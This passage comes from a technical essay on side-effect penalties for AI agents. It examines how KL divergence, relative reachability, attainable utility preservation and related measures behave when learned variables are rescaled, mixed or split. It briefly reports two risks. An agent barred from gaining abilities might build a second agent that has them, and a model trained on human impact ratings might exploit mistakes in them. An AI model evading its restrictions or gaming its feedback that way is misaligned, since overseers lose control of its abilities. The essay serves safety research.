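The simplest measure subtracts the baseline value of each variable from its actual value, so the agent's preference between two actions can depend on the units. Suppose one action moves the valve from 0 to 1 and another moves the level from 2 to 2.5. The distances are 1 and 0.5, but they become 1 and 2 if the learner records the level in a unit a quarter the size.

An obvious fix is to divide each distance by the variable's standard deviation during normal operation, which is 1 for the valve and 1.41 for the level. The distances are then 1 for the valve and 0.35 for the level in any linear unit. But a nonlinear scale can still change their order. If the learner records each variable v as v + v³, the standardised distances are 0.43 for the valve and 0.67 for the level, and the agent's preference reverses again.

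We can solve this problem with percentiles, by measuring a change by the *probability mass crossed*, the share of normal observations that lie between the old value and the new one. Moving the valve from 0 to 1 crosses 0.341 of the distribution, and moving the level from 2 to 2.5 crosses 0.040. These numbers stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of scale, including measuring the level downwards from the lid.

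But this measure gives almost no weight to changes between rare states. A rise in the water level from 5 to 10 covers only 0.0002 of the distribution, because the level is almost never above 5. The agent's penalty would be about 200 times as large for the small move from 2 to 2.5, even if a level of 10 floods the building.

We could give rare states more weight by converting each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The flood would then score 3.5, compared with 1 for the valve and 0.35 for the small move. These scores don't depend on the original scale either, but the same is true of any other conversion that treats high and low percentiles alike, and the footage gives no reason to prefer one. The conversion also requires accurate percentiles for rare states, which appear in the fewest frames. A level higher than any on record has an estimated percentile of 100, so its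 Gaussian score is infinite.

Mixing changes all of these measures. Suppose an action moves the valve (V1) from 0 to 1 while a hose holds the level (V2) at 2. With the true variables, the total probability mass crossed is 0.341. If the learner's second variable is V2 + V1, it moves from 2 to 3 and adds 0.096. If it is V2 + 100·V1, it adds 0.336, so the agent's penalty for the same valve movement is almost twice what it would be with the true variables.

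Counting changed variables, as Colaço Carr and colleagues do, avoids the problem of scale, because whether a variable has changed doesn't depend on its unit. Mixing still affects the count, since the same action counts as one change with the true variables and two with the substitute level. Counting suits a vase, which is either intact or broken, better than a water level, which is never exactly what it would have been otherwise. But the theorem of Brehmer and colleagues assumes that the causal variables are real numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that a learner will recover a variable like the vase's condition.

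### Comparing the probabilities of futures

Distance measures compare one state with another, which causes problems in chaotic systems. If a robot's movements eventually change the weather, the state of the world will differ greatly from the baseline whatever the robot does. Lindner and colleagues suggest instead measuring the divergence between two probability distributions over future states, one given the agent's actions and the other given the baseline actions. In 2021 they knew of no impact measure that did this.

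KL divergence is a natural candidate because invertible recoding doesn't change it. As before, an action that raises the valve's average opening by 1 scores 0.5 nats, whatever the units or mixing of the learned variables.

Computing the divergence directly on the images gives the same 0.5. Learned variables may make it easier to estimate, but its definition doesn't depend on them, so an agent that used the divergence would not need an identifiability theorem.

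However, the divergence doesn't account for how far the effects spread. Suppose the valve's effect on the level is ten times as strong, so that V2 = 10·V1 + U2. The same action now raises the average level by 10 instead of 1, but the divergence is still 0.5 nats, because the level's mechanism is the same with and without the action and cancels out. An agent penalized by this divergence would therefore receive the same penalty for a flood as for a small rise in the level if both came from the same change to the valve.

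KL divergence also becomes infinite when an action leads to something that could not have happened under the baseline. Breaking a vase that would certainly have stayed intact has infinite impact, and so does putting a mug on a shelf where it would certainly never have been. The measure would therefore give the agent no reason to prefer moving the mug to breaking the vase.

We could try to include the downstream effects by calculating a divergence for each variable and adding them up. The valve contributes 0.5. The level's distribution moves from N(0,2) to N(1,2), which contributes 1/(2·2) = 0.25, for a total of 0.75. This total is unaffected by order and scale, but it depends on the mixing:

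| Second variable | Its usual variance | Change in its average | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| V2 + V1 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| V2 − 0.5·V1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

With the stronger valve, the total rises only to 0.995. The level's average moves ten times as far, but its usual spread has also grown, from a variance of 2 to 101, and KL divergence measures the move relative to the spread. Summing over variables also makes the total depend on how many variables the model lists. If somebody attaches ten gauges to the tank and the model treats each reading as a separate variable, the level's contribution of 0.25 is counted ten more times.

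Merging variables can hide an effect altogether. Suppose two pipes feed a tank, with independent inflows that each have distribution N(0,1). An action raises one pipe's mean inflow by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The joint divergence is 1 nat in a model with both inflows and 0 in a model with only their total. Zero is a reasonable answer if people care only about the amount of water, but a poor one if one pipe carries hot water and they also care about the temperature.

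Armstrong and Levinstein had an earlier measure of this kind. They divided possible worlds into cells, each defined by one combination of values of the chosen variables. The penalty was the largest difference, over all cells, between the cell's probability with the AI switched on and its probability with the AI never switched on:

R = max |P(cell | on) − P(cell | off)|

They added in a footnote that continuous variables would need "a sensible binning". The unknown scale of a learned variable affects the penalty through this binning. For the valve alone, with bins one unit wide that start at whole numbers, an AI that raises the average opening by 1 gets a penalty of 0.205. If the learner records the valve in a unit a tenth the size, and the bins are one of these new units wide, the penalty falls to 0.022. Using the four quartiles of normal running as bins avoids this problem and gives a penalty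 of 0.38 on any increasing or decreasing scale.

With quartile bins, the penalty still depends on the number of variables. If we add ten fair coin flips that the AI can't influence, each old cell splits into 1,024 equally likely ones, and the penalty falls by a factor of 1,024. This matters because Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions or billions of variables. Their penalty would still be large if an AI made one particular combination of values likely, as an AI that controlled the world might. They also allowed for "softer" versions of the formula. One option is to add up the absolute differences over all cells and halve the total, which gives the *total variation distance*. The coin flips don't change this distance. For the valve, it approaches 0.383 as the bins become finer, and no invertible recoding changes that limit.

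*Empowerment* measures what an agent could do, not what it has done. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, so it too is unaffected by invertible recoding of the state. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it and found that it measures precision of control more than size of effect. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent has the maximum possible empowerment, though its impact may be small.

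*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem with penalizing an agent for losing empowerment. In one example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent loses some possible futures and gains others, so its empowerment may stay the same, in which case it would receive no penalty for destroying the sushi. A measure that counts possible futures without regard to what they are can't be used to distinguish a fair exchange from a bad one.

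### Which states the agent can still reach

The main proposal of Krakovna and colleagues is *relative reachability*, which does keep track of which possibilities have gone. Let R(x; y) be the agent's best chance of ever getting from state x to state y. The penalty is

average over all states y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

so an agent pays for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been under the baseline. Gaining access to a new state doesn't compensate for losing an old one. The averaging also makes the penalty sensitive to the amount of damage. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

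With a finite list of states, relative reachability passes most of the tests because it uses only which states lead to which, not the values of variables. Replacing V2 with V2 + V1 only relabels the states, as does any other invertible recoding. But the penalty is an average that gives each state equal weight, so it depends on how the model divides the world into states.

Take a robot that could break a vase or jam a drawer. The drawer has two states, free and jammed. One model distinguishes nine arrangements of flowers in the intact vase and has a single state for the broken vase. Another has a single state for the intact vase and distinguishes nine patterns of fragments, which the robot can rearrange by pushing them around. Neither kind of damage can be undone:

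| Model | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for jamming the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nine flower arrangements, one broken state | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One intact state, one broken state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One intact state, nine fragment patterns | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The robot would rather jam the drawer than break the vase if its model has nine flower arrangements, but it would choose to break the vase if its model has nine fragment patterns instead. A network trained on pictures of broken pottery might well learn the finer distinctions among fragments.

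Continuous variables need a volume instead of a count, and volume depends on the scale. Suppose the water in a tank can stand anywhere from 0 to 2 metres. Blocking the drain would make every level below 1 metre unreachable, and a hole halfway up the side would make every level above 1 metre unreachable. Measured by height, each fault removes half the range. If the tank widens so that the amount of water is the square of the height, the amount ranges from 0 to 4 units. Measured by amount, the blocked drain removes a quarter of the range and the hole removes three quarters.

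Mixing can be less of a problem here than a curved scale. If the learner replaces V2 with V2 + c·V1, a plot of the possible states slants to one side, but every region keeps its area, so the share of states that become unreachable doesn't change. This doesn't hold for every mixture that the surrounded-node ambiguity allows, because some also stretch the level by an amount that depends on the valve. In a noisy system, the agent also has no chance of reaching an exact level, so somebody must set a tolerance, in some unit, for how close counts as reaching it.

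We could weight states by how often they occur during normal operation. Probabilities don't depend on scale, and they add up correctly when states merge, so nine states for different flower arrangements together carry the same weight as one state for an intact vase. Since vases are nearly always intact, all three models would give breaking one a penalty close to 1. This measure has the same weakness as percentiles. A tank's emergency drain is almost never open, so an agent that disabled it would get almost no penalty.

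In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their agent gets an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, reaching a randomly drawn goal state. Suppose the agent would need five steps to reach the goal, but would have needed only two if it had done nothing, and each step multiplies the reward by 0.9. The extra reward is then 0.59 instead of 0.81. Under relative reachability with the same discount, the penalty would be the difference, 0.22. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the two measures give the same incentives in deterministic environments.

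They drew the goal uniformly from all states, so their measure depends on the division into states in the same way. The advantage of their measure is that this dependence is easier to see and argue about. People can sensibly discuss whether anybody will ever ask the robot to arrange flowers or fragments, whereas it is hard to say what weight a state should have in an average.

### Rewards on images and rewards on learned variables

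*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn each auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(state, action) − Q_i(state, nothing)|

Here Q_i is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect from then on if it pursued only that reward. Turner and colleagues reasoned that spilling paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and so probably with the designer's true goal, even if nobody has written that goal down. They drew the auxiliary rewards at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one environment.

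Whether AUP passes the tests depends on what its auxiliary rewards refer to. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives one point whenever the camera image shows water above a red line on the wall. The reward an agent can earn then depends on which images it can bring about. Two agents with different internal variables but equally accurate predictions will calculate the same penalty. Reordering, rescaling, mixing, splitting or merging the variables makes no difference to the penalty, provided the agent's model keeps enough information to predict the images and the reward.

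A reward on a learned variable has no such protection, because the footage doesn't determine whether the variable rises or falls with the level. Suppose the level, V2, can be anywhere from 0 to 4 and is now at 2, and an agent considers welding the drain shut. For simplicity, let the attainable value be the highest reward the agent could reach. If the reward is V2, the agent can reach 4 with or without the weld, so the penalty is 0. If the learned variable falls as the level rises, the reward is −V2. Welding then lowers the attainable value from 0 to −2, because the level can no longer drop below 2, and the penalty is 2.

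Mixing variables causes similar errors. Suppose the valve, which could previously open to 1, sticks at 0, but a hose can still fill the tank to 4. The highest attainable level hasn't changed, so a reward on V2 gives a penalty of 0. A reward on V2 + V1 gives a penalty of 1 because its highest attainable value has fallen from 5 to 4.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a reward of this kind in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earns points for making or removing certain cells. Its side effects are the disturbances it causes to green cells, which don't count towards its points. The agent first moved at random and collected 100,000 frames. A variational autoencoder then learned to compress each frame into one number, which served as the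 only auxiliary reward.

A useful penalty doesn't always need an identified variable. The AUP agent caused 28%, 39% and 63% of the side effects that an agent with no penalty caused on three tasks, and about three quarters on a fourth. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, it also earned 11% more reward than the agent with no penalty. A penalty on the distance from the starting grid protected green cells better in some of the static games, but when cells appeared at random, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

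These experiments can't show how much the ambiguity matters, because Turner and colleagues didn't flip the sign of a trained encoder's output, or rescale it, and repeat the test. With the usual symmetric prior, an autoencoder fits equally well if the encoder's output changes sign. They also left out the normalisation used in their earlier paper, so the scale of the output directly affected the penalty. In their main experiments λ rose to 0.1. When they raised it to 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at still higher values it stopped moving. An encoder with outputs ten times as large would have the same effect as raising λ from 0.1 to 1. A fixed prior makes such a large scale difference less likely, but it doesn't determine the sign.

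Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary reward worked because destroying patterns makes many rewards harder to earn, so almost any reward can be used to detect the damage. This is plausible, and if it is right, reversing the encoder's direction would often make little difference. Cracking the tank, for example, makes it harder both to keep the water high and to control it precisely. This explanation works for damage that removes options of every kind, but not for damage like the welded drain, which removes options in only one direction.

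Some of their results also suggest that the choice of reward matters. They tried a random weighted sum of pixels as the auxiliary reward, which is defined on observations and so has no ambiguity from learned variables. It cut side effects by 48% on the task where cells appeared at random but had little effect on the other tasks. A reward can therefore be invariant to every ambiguity and still track damage poorly. They were also surprised to find that using four or eight auxiliary rewards from the encoder did worse than using one.

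### Can normalisation remove the units?

The original version of AUP divides the penalty by a scale, for which Turner and colleagues gave two options: the total reward the agent could attain by doing nothing first, or the penalty for some mild action. They proved that when the scale is the mild action's penalty, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. This is not enough for learned variables, because each one has its own unknown unit.

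Suppose two auxiliary rewards, one on the valve and one on the level, each have an attainable value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Action A lowers the attainable valve reward by 2, and action B lowers the attainable level reward by 3. The mild action changes each by 0.5, so its penalty is 1. The table shows the penalties for A and B under three normalisations. The last one, which is not part of AUP, divides the change in each reward by the mild action's effect on that same reward.

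| Change to the rewards | Divide by total attainable reward | Divide by mild action's penalty | Divide each reward separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.15 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Both multiplied by 10 | 0.10, 0.15 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Valve reward multiplied by 10 | 0.18, 0.03 | 3.6, 0.5 | 4, 6 |
| Constant that adds 10 to each attainable value | 0.05, 0.08 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |

Both of the original options correct for a change of unit shared by all the variables, but not for a change in the valve's unit alone, which makes A look worse than B. Dividing by the total attainable reward also fails when the zero point moves. Turner and colleagues allow that option only when all rewards are positive, but a learned level may have any zero point, so its total could be negative.

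Dividing each reward separately solves these problems but creates others. If the mild action doesn't affect the level, the calculation divides by zero. If it affects the level only slightly, every later change to the level gets a very large penalty. Choosing the mild action therefore in effect chooses the units. Curved scales also remain a problem. Suppose action A lowers the highest attainable level from 4 to 3 and action B lowers it from 4 to 2. B's penalty is twice A's if the reward is V2 but only about one and a half times A's if the reward is V2 + V2³, and dividing both penalties by the same number doesn't change their ratio.

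A method published in May 2026 drops the normalisation and adjusts λ from experience. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the attainable rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for an action and the scores for a cautious default action. After each step, the system updates λ according to whether something undesirable happened:

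new λ = old λ + η·(loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If every overseer's scores become ten times as large, λ can settle at a tenth of its old value. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it if a large enough λ makes the agent safe. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the targets.

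This corrects for a change of unit only if all overseers share it. If one overseer's scores become ten times as large, that overseer gets ten times as much influence relative to the others, and a single λ can't correct for it. The method also has to observe failures to calibrate λ. With a target of 1%, one violation raises λ by 0.99·η and each safe step lowers it by 0.01·η, so 99 safe steps cancel one violation. Learning from failures is acceptable when the failure is faulty code that a reviewer can reject, but it is a bad way to calibrate a robot that could break the only vase in the room.

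### What invariance costs

The table below gives the results for the main measures. For measures based on separate variables, the penalty is the total over all variables.

| Measure | Order | Curved scale | Mixing with parents | Splitting or merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between values | yes | no | no | no |
| Probability mass crossed | yes | yes | no | no |
| KL divergence, whole distribution | yes | yes | yes | only if no information is lost |
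| KL divergence, added over variables | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, finite list of states | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, by volume | yes | no | sometimes | no |
| AUP, rewards on images | yes | yes | yes | yes, if predictions stay accurate |
| AUP, rewards on learned variables | yes | no | no | no |

Passing more tests doesn't make a measure better at preventing harm. A measure that is unchanged by every invertible recoding can depend on how much more or less likely each future becomes, but not on what happens in those futures. So KL divergence is the same for a ripple and a flood, and empowerment is the same for a switch that controls a million houses and a switch that controls one lamp. Any formula that penalized the flood more would need information about which changes matter, and a recoding could then change its result.

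AUP with rewards on images moves this trade-off to the choice of rewards. Ten rewards about the vase and one about the tank will make the agent ten times as sensitive to the vase, all else being equal. AUP also measures changes in what the agent itself can do. As Naiff and Goel explain, an agent that must not gain abilities may be able to get around the restriction by building a second agent that has them.

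Engineers can supply some of what the invariances leave out. Fixing the learned level to a gauge reading in centimetres, for example, removes the unknown scale and can remove the mixing as well. But a penalty measured in a well-defined unit can still favour the more harmful outcome. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the poison.

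People therefore have to say what matters as well as how to measure it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in relative reachability separately and learning the weights from human feedback. This would fix the problem of the flower arrangements and the fragments, provided the weights are attached to situations people can recognise rather than to one model's internal states. Otherwise, retraining the model would make the feedback useless.

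Rewards for familiar tasks may provide the same information with less effort. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with factory equipment. On a more ambitious job, the agent would use the rewards from those earlier tasks as its auxiliary rewards. It would then be penalized for anything that interfered with vases, cleanliness or the equipment, including kinds of damage nobody had listed, so a designer would need only one reward for handling vases instead of a separate penalty for each way to break one.

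Naiff and Goel propose learning the impact measure from people's ratings. They think this should be easier than learning what people value, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. When people disagree about the size of an impact, the agent can act on the highest rating, since overestimating impact only makes it more cautious. The ratings also don't need to cover everything people care about. People can rate the Moon's disappearance as a large impact without valuing the Moon for its own sake, and an agent that leaves such things alone will leave much else alone too.

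These are good reasons to think that a modest amount of human input could help a lot, but it still has substantial drawbacks. Impact measures were attractive because a designer would not have to list everything the robot should leave alone. An anchored measure brings back part of that list, as gauges, weights, tasks or ratings, and is least reliable for whatever the list omits. A robot with auxiliary rewards for vases and clean floors might let the houseplants die if neither task ever involved a plant. Naiff and Goel also warn that a model trained on ratings may learn to exploit mistakes in them. A designer could combine a few anchored rewards with many arbitrary ones, in the hope that the arbitrary ones detect damage nobody thought of. But the two groups would have different units, so the designer would still have to decide how to weigh changes in one against changes in the other.
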